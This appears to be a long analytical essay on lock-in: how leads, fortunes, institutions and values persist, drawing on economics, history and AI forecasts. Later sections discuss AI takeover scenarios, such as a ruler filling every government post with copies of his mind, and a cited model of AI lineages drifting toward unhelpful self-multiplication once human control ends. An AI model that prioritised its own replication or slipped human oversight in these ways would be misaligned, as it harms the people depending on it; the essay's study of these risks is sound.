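In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill argues that even a small lead for one country or coalition could soon become decisive during an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. He assumes that capabilities would grow super-exponentially, which here means with an exponent above 1.

How far the exponent is above 1 matters a great deal. If $p$ is 2, a leader that starts 10% ahead becomes ten times as large as the follower by the time the follower has grown about tenfold. If $p$ is 1.5, the follower must first grow about 216-fold, and if $p$ is 1.1, about 23 trillion-fold. Growth can therefore be super-exponential without a 10% lead ever becoming decisive in practice.

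The trends so far look more like proportional growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that effective training compute, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, has been growing more than tenfold a year. If it grew tenfold every year, a rival six months behind would always have about a third as much as the leader. If it grew a thousandfold a year instead, a rival still six months behind would have about a thirtieth as much.

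MacAskill and Moorhouse expect growth to speed up, because AI could soon supply far more research effort than people can. But if growth jumped to a faster, steady rate, the ratio would widen once, perhaps enough to be decisive, and then stay constant.

All three laws also assume the follower learns nothing from the leader. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes an "AI black hole", in which a few AI companies absorb a large part of the world economy. He considers this an unlikely but extreme risk that depends on how easily and cheaply rivals can catch up with the best models. If copying is cheap, a developer's growth depends partly on its rivals' size, and the ratio can fall even when the exponent is above 1.

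*Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, mostly assumes proportional growth. For example, they expect that once machines can do all the work, countries' relative incomes per person will stay roughly proportional to their starting capital per person. Among individuals, though, they expect the wealth of the rich to grow faster. Over long periods, a small but permanent difference in growth rates can matter more than the size of the initial lead. If one family starts 10% richer than another, and its wealth grows at 6% a year while the other's grows at 5%, it will be about 2.8 times as rich after a century and about 14,000 times as rich after a thousand years.

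### Does success breed success?

It is hard to tell from ordinary data whether early success causes later success, because talented people tend to have both. Experiments can separate the effect of early success from the effect of talent by assigning early success at random.

In the Music Lab experiment, which Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published in 2006, more than 14,000 people listened to songs by unknown bands and could download the ones they liked. The researchers showed some participants nothing about other people's choices and divided the rest among eight separate "worlds", where participants could see how often others in the same world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds started with the same 48 songs and no downloads.

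Download counts made success more unequal and less predictable. One song ranked 26th in the group that didn't see download counts, but came first in one group that did and 40th in another. Download counts had a stronger effect when the site listed songs in order of popularity. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

In a later experiment, Salganik and Watts showed some participants false counts that reversed the songs' actual popularity. Most songs that falsely appeared popular did become more popular, but over time the very best songs recovered much of the popularity they had lost. An undeserved lead can therefore wear off if enough people try the alternatives, though this was easy for the participants because a song takes only a few minutes to hear.

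Arnout van de Rijt and co-authors (2014) gave people and projects early success on real websites. They donated to randomly chosen projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, rated product reviews as helpful, gave awards to Wikipedia editors and added signatures to online petitions. In all four cases, the recipients later had more success than similar people or projects the researchers had left alone, but larger gifts helped little more than small ones.

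These diminishing returns resemble square-root growth more than squared growth. They suggest that luck alone rarely produces runaway success, at least when the advantage is attention or approval. But a company can invest its profits, which a petition can't do with signatures, so we need other evidence about wealth.

### How quickly do inherited advantages fade?

If each generation inherits a fraction $r$ of the previous generation's advantage over the average, then $r^n$ of the original advantage remains after $n$ generations. If $r$ is 0.75 and a generation lasts 25 years, the advantage halves about every 60 years. After a thousand years, or 40 generations, $0.75^{40}$ of it remains, which is about one part in 100,000.

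| Fraction inherited per generation ($r$) | Half-life | Left after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 years | about one part in a trillion |
| 0.75 | 60 years | one part in 100,000 |
| 0.9 | 164 years | 1.5% |
| 0.95 | 338 years | 13% |
| 0.983 | about 1,000 years | 50% |

For half of an advantage to last a thousand years, each generation can lose only about 1.7% of what it inherits. A society with an $r$ of 0.9 would strike most people as very rigid, but it would still lose 10% per generation, which is far too much.

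The formula describes the average outcome for many families who start with the same advantage, and any one family may do much better or worse. It also doesn't show whether a society becomes more equal, because new families can become rich as fast as the old ones fall back, leaving wealth just as concentrated among different families.

*Intergenerational mobility in the very long run* (Barone and Mocetti, 2021) provides the longest comparison of this kind, between residents of Florence in the tax census of 1427 and taxpayers with the same surnames in 2011. About 800 surnames appeared in both sets of records, covering some 52,000 modern taxpayers. The elasticity of modern earnings with respect to the ancestors' earnings was about 0.04. If families with one surname earned ten times as much as families with another in 1427, we would expect modern taxpayers with the first surname to earn $10^{0.04}$,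 or about 1.1, times as much as those with the second.

Barone and Mocetti also compared surnames near the top of the 1427 distribution (the 90th percentile) with surnames near the bottom (the 10th). Modern taxpayers with the high-ranking surnames earned about 5% more and had about 12% more real estate wealth. The differences are small, but most economists would have expected none. The usual estimate for Italy today is that parents pass about half of an earnings advantage to their children. At that rate, only about two millionths of the advantage would remain after 19 generations ($0.5^{19}$).

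If $r$ was constant over the 19 generations, an elasticity of 0.04 implies that it was about 0.84. The advantage would then halve every 120 years or slightly more, and less than half a percent of it would remain after a thousand years. But $r$ probably wasn't constant, because Barone and Mocetti find that mobility was much lower in the fifteenth century than it is now. The same elasticity would fit an $r$ slightly above 0.9 until the nineteenth century, followed by a fall to 0.5. If grandparents also influence their grandchildren directly, an earlier $r$ of just over 0.6 would be enough.

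Sharing a surname doesn't prove descent, and some modern taxpayers are probably descended from later migrants to the city. But when Barone and Mocetti reassigned the surnames at random a million times, less than 1% of the reassignments produced an estimate as large as the real one. The surnames recorded in 1427 that have since disappeared are a bigger problem, because they belonged to about a third of the households. If we assume that those households' descendants inherited no advantage, the elasticity falls to 0.016. That still implies an $r$ of about 0.80, so the estimate of $r$ is less sensitive to this assumption than the elasticity is.

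Gregory Clark's *The Son Also Rises* (2014) uses surnames to follow social status over centuries, as far back as 1300 in England. He argues that families have an underlying status that persists at a rate of around 0.8 per generation, and that any single measure, such as income, reflects it imperfectly. For example, suppose half the variation in income comes from underlying status and half from luck. The correlation between parents' and children's incomes is then $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$. Between grandparents and grandchildren, it is $0.5 \times 0.8^2 = 0.32$, twice the 0.16 we would get by squaring 0.4. Averaging over everyone with the same surname cancels out much of the luck, so surname averages should show the slower decline in underlying status.

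Clark's critics, including Raj Chetty and colleagues, object that he chose surnames typical of elites or of disadvantaged groups, so his figures may describe how slowly ethnic and social groups converge rather than how slowly individual families do. Barone and Mocetti avoided this problem by using all the surnames they could match in one city, though their result would also fit underlying status persisting at a rate of 0.8 to 0.9 per generation.

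The distinction between families and groups matters because discrimination can keep a group poor, and a disadvantage that other people impose isn't soft lock-in. But even if Clark is right about families, a persistence rate of 0.8 per generation leaves only about one part in 7,500 of a family's initial advantage after a thousand years.

In *Profits in the Long Run* (1986), the economist Dennis Mueller studied a similar question about companies, using data on several hundred large American manufacturers from 1950 to 1972. Unusually high or low profits tended to move back towards the average, but he estimated that many firms' profits would level off before reaching it. For example, a firm that started with profits 10 percentage points above average might lose 7 points within a few years and keep the other 3.

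If the last 3 points were permanent, $r^n$ would greatly understate how long advantages last. But 23 years of data can't show that they are permanent. An advantage that halved every century would lose only about 15% in that time, which is easy to mistake for no loss. Florence's records are better evidence about slow decay because they span nearly six centuries.

### Capital after full automation

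The Florentine and manufacturing data come from economies that needed human labour. Trammell and Patel argue that the forces limiting inherited wealth would be much weaker in an economy that didn't need human labour.

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. In their view, extra capital, such as hammers, is of little use without workers to use it, so when the rich accumulated capital, they lowered the return on it and raised wages. If machines can do all the work, extra hammers stay useful because owners can build more robots to use them.

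Economists often describe this with a production function in which capital's share of income is

$$\frac{aK^{\rho}}{aK^{\rho} + (1-a)L^{\rho}},$$

where $K$ is capital, $L$ is labour, $a$ sets how important capital is, and $\rho$ measures how easily capital can replace labour. Suppose capital starts with 30% of income, and capital per worker then rises tenfold while technology stays the same. If $\rho$ is −1, so that the two need each other, capital's share falls to about 4%. If $\rho$ is 0.5, it rises to about 58% and approaches 100% as capital keeps growing. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 77 studies which found that capital has not been a close substitute for labour in the United States.

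Income would then be distributed much like capital, which is already very unequal. The Gini coefficient is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is about 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, and Trammell and Patel estimate that it is above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. They think the coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95 if everyone paid the same tax rate, saved at the same rate and earned the same return. It would keep rising if the rich saved more or earned higher returns.

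They give two reasons to think that higher returns for the rich would last. First, private companies, whose shares most people can't buy, have grown from 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 to 19%. Second, some founders now become rich without having inherited much, which partly offsets the advantage of inherited wealth, but in a fully automated economy machines would do the work of entrepreneurs, and the people who already own those machines could leave them to their children.

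Trammell and Patel conclude that without redistribution, nearly everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest at the time of the transition, or to their heirs. The winners among them would be those who save the most, invest for long-run growth and keep their descendants from spending the money.

Piketty himself claims less, at least in his talk *New thoughts on capital in the twenty-first century*, where he says that wealth becomes highly but not infinitely concentrated when the return on capital exceeds economic growth. Random losses, large families and extravagant heirs keep breaking up fortunes, so concentration can settle at a high level. The dispute over Trammell and Patel's conclusion is largely about whether forces like these would still limit concentration after automation.

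### What could stop fortunes from compounding?

*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* objects that capital can push labour's share to zero only if its return always exceeds depreciation plus what savers require for waiting. Scarce land could eventually prevent this, and so could rapid progress, because each new generation of machines makes the last one less valuable. Suppose savers require a return of 5 a year on chips worth 100. If the chips produce 36 a year and lose 30 in value, investors gain 6 and keep buying. If faster progress raises the loss to 33, they gain only 3 and stop. The loss of 30 is in line with an estimate cited by Trammell and Patel that AI chips lose about 30% of their value a year.

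Falling returns are a good reason to doubt that capital would grow without limit, but they don't necessarily spread wealth more evenly. If returns fall to 3%, a family willing to save for a 2% return keeps saving, while one that requires 5% starts to spend its capital. The mathematician Frank Ramsey suggested in 1928 that the most patient people would end up owning all the capital.

**Division among heirs.** If heirs marry people without fortunes and have two children each, the inheritance halves in every generation. To keep each heir's position relative to the average, the family's wealth must then grow about 2.8 percentage points a year faster than average wealth. This has been a serious obstacle for most families, but it would be much smaller if returns were several times higher. Families can also limit the division if heirs marry each other, or if parents leave everything to one child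 or to a trust.

**Consumption.** If each generation has a 10% chance of squandering the family fortune, only about 1.5% of fortunes survive 40 generations. Trammell and Patel expect this to become the main natural limit on dynasties, and think a family that spent its capital could almost never recover. They also expect rich people to try to prevent such spending with trusts, and perhaps with AI systems that stick to a fixed policy.

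But extravagance would do little to reduce concentration in an economy without workers. When an heir buys a yacht today, part of the price goes to shipbuilders as wages. If machines build the yacht, the whole price goes to the people who own the machines and materials, so the purchase only moves wealth from one owner of capital to another.

**Taxation.** In the earlier example of two families, an extra tax of about 1% a year on the richer family's wealth would stop the ratio from growing. Trammell and Patel favour a progressive tax on capital, with particularly high rates on large inheritances. They point out that redistribution would become easier in one respect, because a government would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to encourage them to work.

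Capital could move more easily to avoid taxes if it didn't need skilled workers nearby. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one raises its tax, so all new investment goes to the other. At an interest rate of 5%, the low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax country after around a decade. At 100%, this would take less than a year. Governments could agree on a common tax, but a country that refused might attract so much capital that it outgrew the countries trying to punish it.

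A tax would also have to last as long as the fortunes do. If the families' growth rates differ by one percentage point, a century without the tax multiplies the ratio between their fortunes by about 2.6.

**Expropriation.** According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson thinks it is contradictory to assume both that AI dominates the economy and that property law remains stable. History partly supports his doubts. If revolutions, conquests and new governments together wiped out fortunes about as often as past states ended, fewer than one fortune in a hundred would last a thousand years. Owners can lower the risk by spreading their wealth across countries, but this wouldn't protect them from a worldwide upheaval.

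Human owners could also lose their wealth without confiscation. In a comment published with Trammell and Patel's essay, a reader argues that AI systems would end up owning nearly all capital, because new kinds of capital would appear quickly and AI systems would know more about them than human investors do. Ownership might then stay extremely concentrated even if no present-day family kept its share.

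Police and courts protect fortunes, so inherited wealth always depends more on enforcement than the seven-day week does. It is still mostly soft lock-in if voters could raise taxes or change property law but choose not to. The lock-in hardens if the owners gain the power to stop voters from making those changes. Trammell and Patel warn that revolutions may be much easier to suppress when a ruling elite has an army of obedient robots.

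## Does competition between societies undo entrenched arrangements?

The owners of great fortunes might stop voters in one country from changing the law, but they would find it harder to do so in every other country too. A society with a harmful arrangement may lose wealth, people or wars to a society without it, or its rulers may see the difference and copy their neighbours. Either way, the arrangement can end even if people there were never likely to abandon it on their own.

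Small differences in growth compound, as they do with family fortunes. If an arrangement slows a country's growth by 0.1 percentage points a year, a rival without it that starts equally rich will be 2.7 times as rich after a thousand years. Competition could therefore disadvantage a country even if its arrangement slows growth too little for anyone to notice in a lifetime, provided that the rival stays independent and keeps growing faster.

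### Japan's guns

Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, and Japanese smiths were making copies within two years. By the 1590s, gunners made up about 30% of Japanese forces. The Tokugawa family won the civil wars soon afterwards and ruled as shoguns (military rulers) from 1603 to 1868. They put gunmaking under official control and later paid some gunsmiths a stipend whether or not they made any guns. The smiths of Sakai, a major centre, made 3,883 guns in 1653 but about 500 a year by 1700.

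Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, made this history famous in his 1979 book *Giving Up the Gun*. He argued that the Japanese turned away from guns for more than two centuries after 1637, which Kirkus Reviews called history's one successful attempt to turn back the clock. Enomoto (2018), in an article named after the book, says Japanese historians reject this account. In 1687, villagers in the Matsumoto domain, a territory ruled by a lord under the shogun, owned more than 1,000 guns, while its warriors had 200. In the villages of Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745, and the number of guns had risen to 586 by 1836. Villagers used them mostly for hunting and protecting crops from animals.

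Japan therefore kept its guns but largely stopped developing them for war. This was partly hard lock-in, because the government restricted who could make and buy weapons. But the restrictions were also easy to maintain. Japan fought no serious war for more than two centuries after 1638, so its outdated weapons did it no obvious harm.

That changed in 1853, when an American squadron that included steam warships arrived and demanded that Japan open its ports. The government lifted its ban on building large ships the same year, and the domains began buying modern rifles and artillery. Western ships bombarded two of them, Satsuma and Chōshū, in the 1860s. Both rearmed quickly, and in 1868 they led the overthrow of the shogunate. The arrangement had lasted for over two hundred years, but its survival had depended on stronger foreign powers staying away.

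Perrin also took the episode as proof that an economy without growth can support a prosperous, civilised life, but Watt (1979), in *a giant step back*, could not see how it proved this. Even if life in Tokugawa Japan was good, Japan could stay technologically behind only until a more advanced country took an interest in it.

### Europe's division

The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that Europe benefited from never having another empire like Rome's. No later state ruled most of Europe for long, so no ruler could impose a harmful policy on the whole continent or stop a useful invention everywhere. Columbus, for example, was refused money by Portugal before Spain funded his voyage. When China's Ming dynasty ended its ocean voyages in the 1430s, no rival Chinese court existed to continue them. France lost well over 100,000 Protestants after it outlawed their religion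 in 1685, and many took their skills to its competitors.

The economic historian Philip Hoffman had already argued in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015) that division and frequent war are not enough. Eighteenth-century India had many warring states, but they did not lead the world in military technology. Hoffman thinks rulers also had to be able to raise large sums for war without much political difficulty, and to adopt one another's innovations easily. This seems a fair objection to any theory that relies on division alone, though it leaves open whether Europe could have developed as it did without division.

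Political division also doesn't remove arrangements that all the rivals share. Christianity and hereditary monarchy were nearly universal in Europe for centuries, despite constant wars between the states. Division doesn't always last, either. China's Warring States competed fiercely until one of them, Qin, conquered the others in 221 BCE.

Competition can therefore undo an arrangement only if several societies make their own decisions and at least one of them does without it. The arrangement must also do enough harm to affect wealth, migration or war, and people must hear about the alternative or feel pressure from abroad. Even then, a government may respond by blocking the alternative. After about three million people had left East Germany for the West, its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, which turned a choice to stay into hard lock-in.

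### When every society has the same arrangement

If every country has the same arrangement, nobody can see how much better a country would do without it. A harmful arrangement can then persist because no country is outcompeting the others by avoiding it.

Independent countries still give the world more chances to find out whether dropping an arrangement works better. Suppose ten countries share an arrangement, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of dropping it. The chance that at least one drops it reaches 50% after about 69 years, and the others may follow if that country prospers. If a single government decides for everyone, with the same 0.1% yearly chance, reaching 50% takes about 690 years. The ten countries would be less independent than they look if all their governments took advice from the same AI model.

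However, competition can protect a worldwide arrangement if it has strong network effects. A country that alone adopted an eight-day week would have trouble arranging trade and travel with the rest of the world, so it would have a reason to return to seven days.

### MacAskill and Hanson on limiting competition

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill worries that competition between cultures could eventually leave only one culture. A culture can spread by conquest, by attracting immigrants, by coping better with new conditions or by having more children. None of these makes its values morally better. If one culture took over the world, it would face much less pressure to change, because no competing value system would remain to displace it.

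MacAskill therefore wants to limit some kinds of competition. For example, he suggests international norms or laws to stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops one firm from dominating a market. He also wants humanity to spend a long time, perhaps many centuries, reflecting on its values before it does anything irreversible. But people would have to make some institutions and ideas permanent to keep other values open to change, which MacAskill calls the "lock-in paradox".

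The economist Robin Hanson responded in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He thinks MacAskill mixes up takeover and selection. In a takeover, one power with stable values gains control of the world and prevents anyone from departing from those values. In selection, nobody is in control, but the values that best help their holders compete become the most common. A takeover produces hard lock-in, while selection can produce a lasting outcome without enforcement.

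MacAskill thinks advanced AI could make a takeover permanent, partly because AI systems could copy themselves and would never have to die. Hanson replies that immortality doesn't make values stable. Nations and firms can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age as people do, but programmers keep changing it and it still deteriorates. He adds that immortality doesn't lead to a takeover either, since immortal beings could keep competing with one another.

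Hanson seems right about immortality alone, but an institution run by AI systems could take other precautions. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in their report for Forethought, suggest consulting fresh copies unaffected by later experience, or letting many copies vote. If 11 copies each had an independent 10% chance of having drifted from their original values, the chance that a majority had drifted would be only about 1 in 3,400. But copies with similar experiences might drift together, which would make voting much less useful. Somebody would also have to want these precautions, so they are better evidence that deliberate lock-in is possible than that values would become fixed by default.

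Hanson mainly worries that MacAskill's remedy could bring about what MacAskill fears. A central power strong enough to limit competition between nations might also be strong enough to fix everyone's values, and Hanson guesses that values would converge much faster under such a power than under competition. As an invented example, suppose that without regulation there is a 0.1% chance each year that one culture takes over. A regulator reduces this to 0.02% but has a 0.2% chance each year of imposing its own values, so the total risk more than doubles, to 0.22%. Neither MacAskill nor Hanson shows which risk is actually larger. MacAskill's proposal looks safer if several strong countries hold each other to the rules than if they all hand their power to one regulator.

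### A lasting outcome that nobody chose

Selection can change a whole society's values even if nobody wants it to. Suppose 2% of people hold values that lead their group to grow 1% a year faster than everyone else, because they have more children or win more converts. After about 390 years they are the majority, and after about 850 they make up 99% of the population. Groups that return to the old values lose ground again, even though nobody has forbidden those values. The new values can stay dominant for as long as they keep their advantage. Hanson assumes a stable universe, but new technology or environmental change could favour different values.

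*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI systems that compete for computing power. In the model, AI copies that share a policy form a lineage, and a generation is one cycle of training and deployment. In each generation, a copy either helps people, which takes a fraction $c$ of the resources it could use to multiply, or uses all of those resources to multiply. With probability $p$, a failure hits all the copies at once.

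Copies need repairs to recover from a failure. Lineages can provide some of these themselves, with capacity $h_A$, and people provide others, with capacity $h_H$. People support a helpful copy with probability $s$ and an unhelpful one with probability $1-s$. If people offer only repairs after failures, then for $s$ above ½ the share of helpful behaviour that grows fastest in the long run is

$$f^* = \frac{p}{c} - \frac{1-p}{2s-1}\left(1-s+\frac{h_A}{h_H}\right),$$

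or 0 or 1 if the formula gives a value outside that range. Helping people works like insurance. A lineage grows more slowly in normal times, but more of its copies survive when something goes wrong.

If failures happen in 2% of generations and helping uses 10% of a copy's resources, selection favours helpful behaviour at most 20% of the time. This falls to about 15% if people identify helpful copies with 95% accuracy, and to about 4% if lineages also have a tenth of people's repair capacity. Helpful behaviour disappears in the long run if accuracy is 85.5% or lower, even if lineages can't repair themselves. It also disappears once lineages have about 20% of people's repair capacity, even if people's accuracy is perfect.

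Rewards in normal times can have a much larger effect. If people give the copies they support extra resources worth a fraction $B$ of normal growth, selection favours fully helpful behaviour when $(2s-1)B$ is at least $c$. If accuracy is 95% ($s = 0.95$) and helpful behaviour reduces growth by 10% ($c = 0.1$), $B$ needs to be only about 11%.

People can also make AI systems helpful by restricting the unhelpful ones, but in the model this doesn't last once the restrictions end. The population then shifts towards the behaviour that the remaining human support favours, if any lineage still has it. Suppose being fully helpful reduces an AI's reproduction by 5% per AI generation, there are 50 AI generations per human generation, failures are rare, and people support all copies equally. If 99% of copies are fully helpful when the restrictions end and the rest never help, the helpful share falls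 to about 88% after one human generation, 37% after two and 4% after three.

The decline can be much slower if human support still partly rewards helpfulness. Lo and Zhao simulated three such cases, in which the long-run share of helpful behaviour was between 20% and 48%. The share averaged at least 87% during the first human generation after control ended, and it took a median of 12 to 45 human generations, or roughly 300 to 1,350 years, to get close to its long-run level. Helpful behaviour could therefore look permanent for a long time while selection was slowly reducing it.

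Human support might not last either. Checking which AI systems are helpful takes effort, but everyone may share the benefits, so people have a reason to leave the checking to others. If the AI population grows while repair capacity stays fixed, each system could also get less repair.

Lo and Zhao regard their thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts, because the parameters are hard to estimate. Companies now decide which AI models to copy, and customers pay for useful ones, so the rewards of helpfulness may be much greater than its disadvantages. Their model also doesn't predict whether human control will end. I think its most useful lesson is that enforced behavior may not last once enforcement ends. Membership of Sweden's church similarly declined after people became free to leave.

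### What if values don't affect success?

In Lo and Zhao's model, selection changes behaviour because helping people puts the helper at a disadvantage. *The strategy-stealing assumption*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano (posting as paulfchristiano, 2019), discusses an assumption under which values would not affect competition. The assumption is that for any strategy an AI system with different values might use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use an equivalent one and gain about as much influence. The name comes from game theory, where mathematicians can sometimes prove that the second player has no guaranteed way to win, because the first player could use the same strategy.

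If this is true, a group that starts with 30% of the world's resources can expect to keep about 30% of the influence, whatever it values. Competition would then preserve the existing mix of values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that a similar condition might stabilise the world's values by default if combined with several others, including human immortality and an end to disruptive inventions.

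An AI system that wanted to help people could imitate an unhelpful rival by multiplying first and helping later. It would avoid the disadvantage in Lo and Zhao's model for as long as it waited, but people might badly need its help during that time.

Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI alignment, objects in the comments that people make mistakes an ideal strategist would avoid. He argues that an AI system that respects its user's short-term preferences might repeat those mistakes, and one with other values could exploit them. Christiano replies that the first system could still act on a general preference for gaining flexible influence and keeping control of it. But he accepts that people who care less about the long-term future will have less influence over it, and he worries that some will hand their resources to AI systems that don't share their values.

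A group may also be able to copy a strategy but not want to. For example, a group that cares more about enjoying the present could save as much as a thriftier group, but it has less reason to. If it saved less, its share of the wealth would shrink, as Ramsey expected of impatient savers.

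## What does generational turnover change, and what if it slows?

Even a society without competitors keeps losing its members and has to pass its arrangements on to new ones. An entrenched arrangement can therefore end either because people revise their views or because people with other views replace them.

Generational turnover can change a society even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose adult life lasts 60 years, and 30% of today's adults want to drop an arrangement, compared with 70% of people now reaching adulthood. If later generations of new adults split the same way as the current one, support for dropping it reaches 50% after 30 years and 70% after 60. If adult life lasted 600 years, reaching 50% would take 300 years. If new adults instead hold the same views as the people they replace, support stays at 30% however many generations pass.

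### How often do adults change their minds?

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tested 183 questions from an American survey that interviewed the same people three times over four years. They compared two models of how a person's answer $y_t$ changes:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + v_t \qquad \text{or} \qquad y_t = U + v_t.$$

In the first model, a new experience $v_t$ changes the answer, and the changed answer becomes the starting point for the next interview. In the second, the effect fades and the person returns to a settled baseline $U$.

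One question asked whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered it all three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all these changes were slips or passing moods, about half of the 257 would have repeated their new answer at the third interview, because the first answer was as likely to be the unusual one as the second. 147 people repeated it, about 18 more than half. Kiley and Vaisey treat this as evidence of about 18 lasting changes. The better estimate is probably 37, because if 37 people changed for good and half of the other 220 repeated their new answer, the total would be 37 plus 110, or 147. Either way, fewer than 2% of the sample lastingly changed their minds.

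Most of the other questions gave similar results. About 40% showed no evidence of lasting change. When people did change, the change sometimes lasted because of something outside them, such as the friends they made after joining a church. Lasting change was more common among younger people on 14 questions and among older people on eight. All six questions about gay rights showed some lasting change, probably because the issue was so prominent at the time.

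However, if everybody moves in the same direction by the same amount, the model counts this as a change in the average, not as individual change. Four years is also a short time. *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* (Lersch 2023) used six longer-running panel studies and found strong evidence that adults change lastingly as they go through life, though these changes are small compared with the stable differences between people.

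Small rates of revision can matter over long periods. If 1.6% of people changed their minds every two years (about the rate for the abortion question), permanently and in the same direction, half the population would have changed after about 84 years. Replacement is usually faster than this when the young disagree with the old. But if people lived for many centuries, societies would change their views mainly through revision.

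### Planck's principle

The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth wins mainly because its opponents die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. The few direct tests gave this idea little support, since older scientists did not seem much slower than younger ones to accept revolutionary theories.

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested a version of the idea on ordinary research. They identified 452 leading life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. They compared the 3,076 narrow fields these scientists had worked in with about 31,000 similar fields whose leading scientist was still alive.

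After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published about 21% fewer papers in the field, relative to the comparison fields. Scientists who had never worked with the dead scientist published about 9% more. Their increase was largest, at about 38%, for papers that later ranked among the most cited 1% of their year. Most of the additional papers came from people who had previously done little or no work in the field, and they drew on newer ideas from elsewhere.

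Hardly any of the 452 leading scientists had been in a position to keep outsiders out. In the five years before they died, only three sat on the panels that review grant applications to the main American funder, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders mostly stayed away because they didn't want to challenge such an eminent figure. That makes these fields a good example of soft lock-in that ended when the leading scientist died.

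However, outsiders published less after a scientist's death in fields where the scientist's collaborators controlled much of the funding or held editorial positions, although most of these differences were not statistically significant. These gatekeepers could preserve the arrangement after the scientist was gone.

The study only partly supports Planck. The newcomers were often established scientists from other fields, so a change of leader mattered more than a change of generation. If so, retirement might have much the same effect as death, provided the retired scientist stopped working in the field. The newcomers' papers also didn't usually overturn the field's accepted ideas, and the newcomers didn't publish more overall, because they wrote less about other subjects. All this evidence comes from the life sciences. In particle physics, where research needs enormous shared machines, insiders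 might find it easier to choose the next leader.

### How minorities survive turnover

Some religious minorities have lasted for many generations among much larger populations. If children always copied random members of society, such small groups would tend to disappear by chance. Around 2000, the economists Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier proposed a model to explain how these minorities survive.

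Suppose a share $q$ of parents have trait A, and the others have trait B. Parents with trait A pass it on directly with probability $d_A$, and parents with trait B do so with probability $d_B$. Children who don't learn a trait from their parents copy a random member of the population. From one generation to the next, the share with trait A then changes by

$$\Delta q = q(1-q)(d_A - d_B).$$

Parents in a large majority can make less effort to pass on their trait, because a child who copies a stranger will probably pick it up anyway. Parents in a small minority have to rely mostly on their own effort. If a parent values having a like-minded child at $W$, and effort $d$ lowers the parent's payoff by $d^2/2$, the best $d$ is $W$ multiplied by the share of people with the other trait.

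For example, let $W$ be 0.3 for parents with trait A and 0.9 for parents with trait B. When A has a 5% share, $d_A$ is 0.285 and $d_B$ is 0.045, so the minority grows. At 25%, both are 0.225 and the shares stop changing. If an accident moves the minority away from 25%, about half of the deviation disappears within three generations. Turnover can therefore replace every individual without changing the mix of traits, and it can even restore the old mix after a disturbance.

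Bisin, Giorgio Topa and Verdier later applied a version of the model to American marriages. They found that Protestants, Catholics and Jews behaved as if they strongly preferred children of their own faith and went to some trouble to raise them in it. But the minority survives in the model only because its parents want children like themselves. Many immigrant parents would rather their children spoke the majority's language, and the old language can then disappear within a few generations.

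The result also depends on whom the children copy. Suppose that instead of copying a random person, they learned from an AI assistant that always displayed trait B. Parents with trait A would raise $d_A$ to 0.3, but no child would pick up trait A outside the family. The minority would shrink from 25% to 7.5% after one generation and to less than 1% after three. This invented case shows how a diverse society could become uniform even if nobody stopped minority parents from teaching their children.

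### If people stopped ageing

An end to ageing could slow generational turnover a great deal, though perhaps less than it first appears. If people stopped dying but kept having children, and the population grew by 1% a year, the newcomers would outnumber the original population after about 70 years. Older people might still hold most of the positions of authority and the wealth by then. If nobody in a research field wanted to challenge its leading scientist, that reluctance could last as long as the scientist kept working.

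Death from old age seems to be a fairly small part of a dictator's risk of losing power. In their report for Forethought, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, unpublished as of 2023. He estimated that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only about four more years. They also cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that the death of leaders was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China.

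Sandberg and Caplan could both be right. Suppose a dictator has a 10% chance each year of losing power through coups, wars and revolts, and another 2% chance of dying of old age. Ending ageing would raise the expected reign from about 8 years to 10. For a secure dictator, with a 1% annual chance of overthrow and a 4% chance of dying of old age, it would raise the expected reign from 20 years to 100. If 95% of dictators gained nothing and the other 5% gained 80 years each, the average gain would be four years. The secure minority matters much more for lock-in, so the average understates the risk.

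Digital minds could avoid ageing, and with copies in several places they could also survive accidents and assassination attempts. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill imagines Stalin filling every post in the government, police and army with copies of his mind. This would be hard lock-in, since the copies could suppress any opposition. A population of digital minds with no such ruler could still change its views, and Hanson is right that immortality alone doesn't stop anyone's values from changing.

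### Designed successors

Longer lives may matter less than greater control over what the next generation wants. MacAskill expects that most future minds will be AI systems whose developers choose their preferences, and that parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. He suggests that Planck's principle, that new scientific ideas win acceptance as a new generation replaces the old one, may also apply to moral progress. If societies improve partly because children don't fully share their parents' values, people who can design their successors might unintentionally end this kind of progress.

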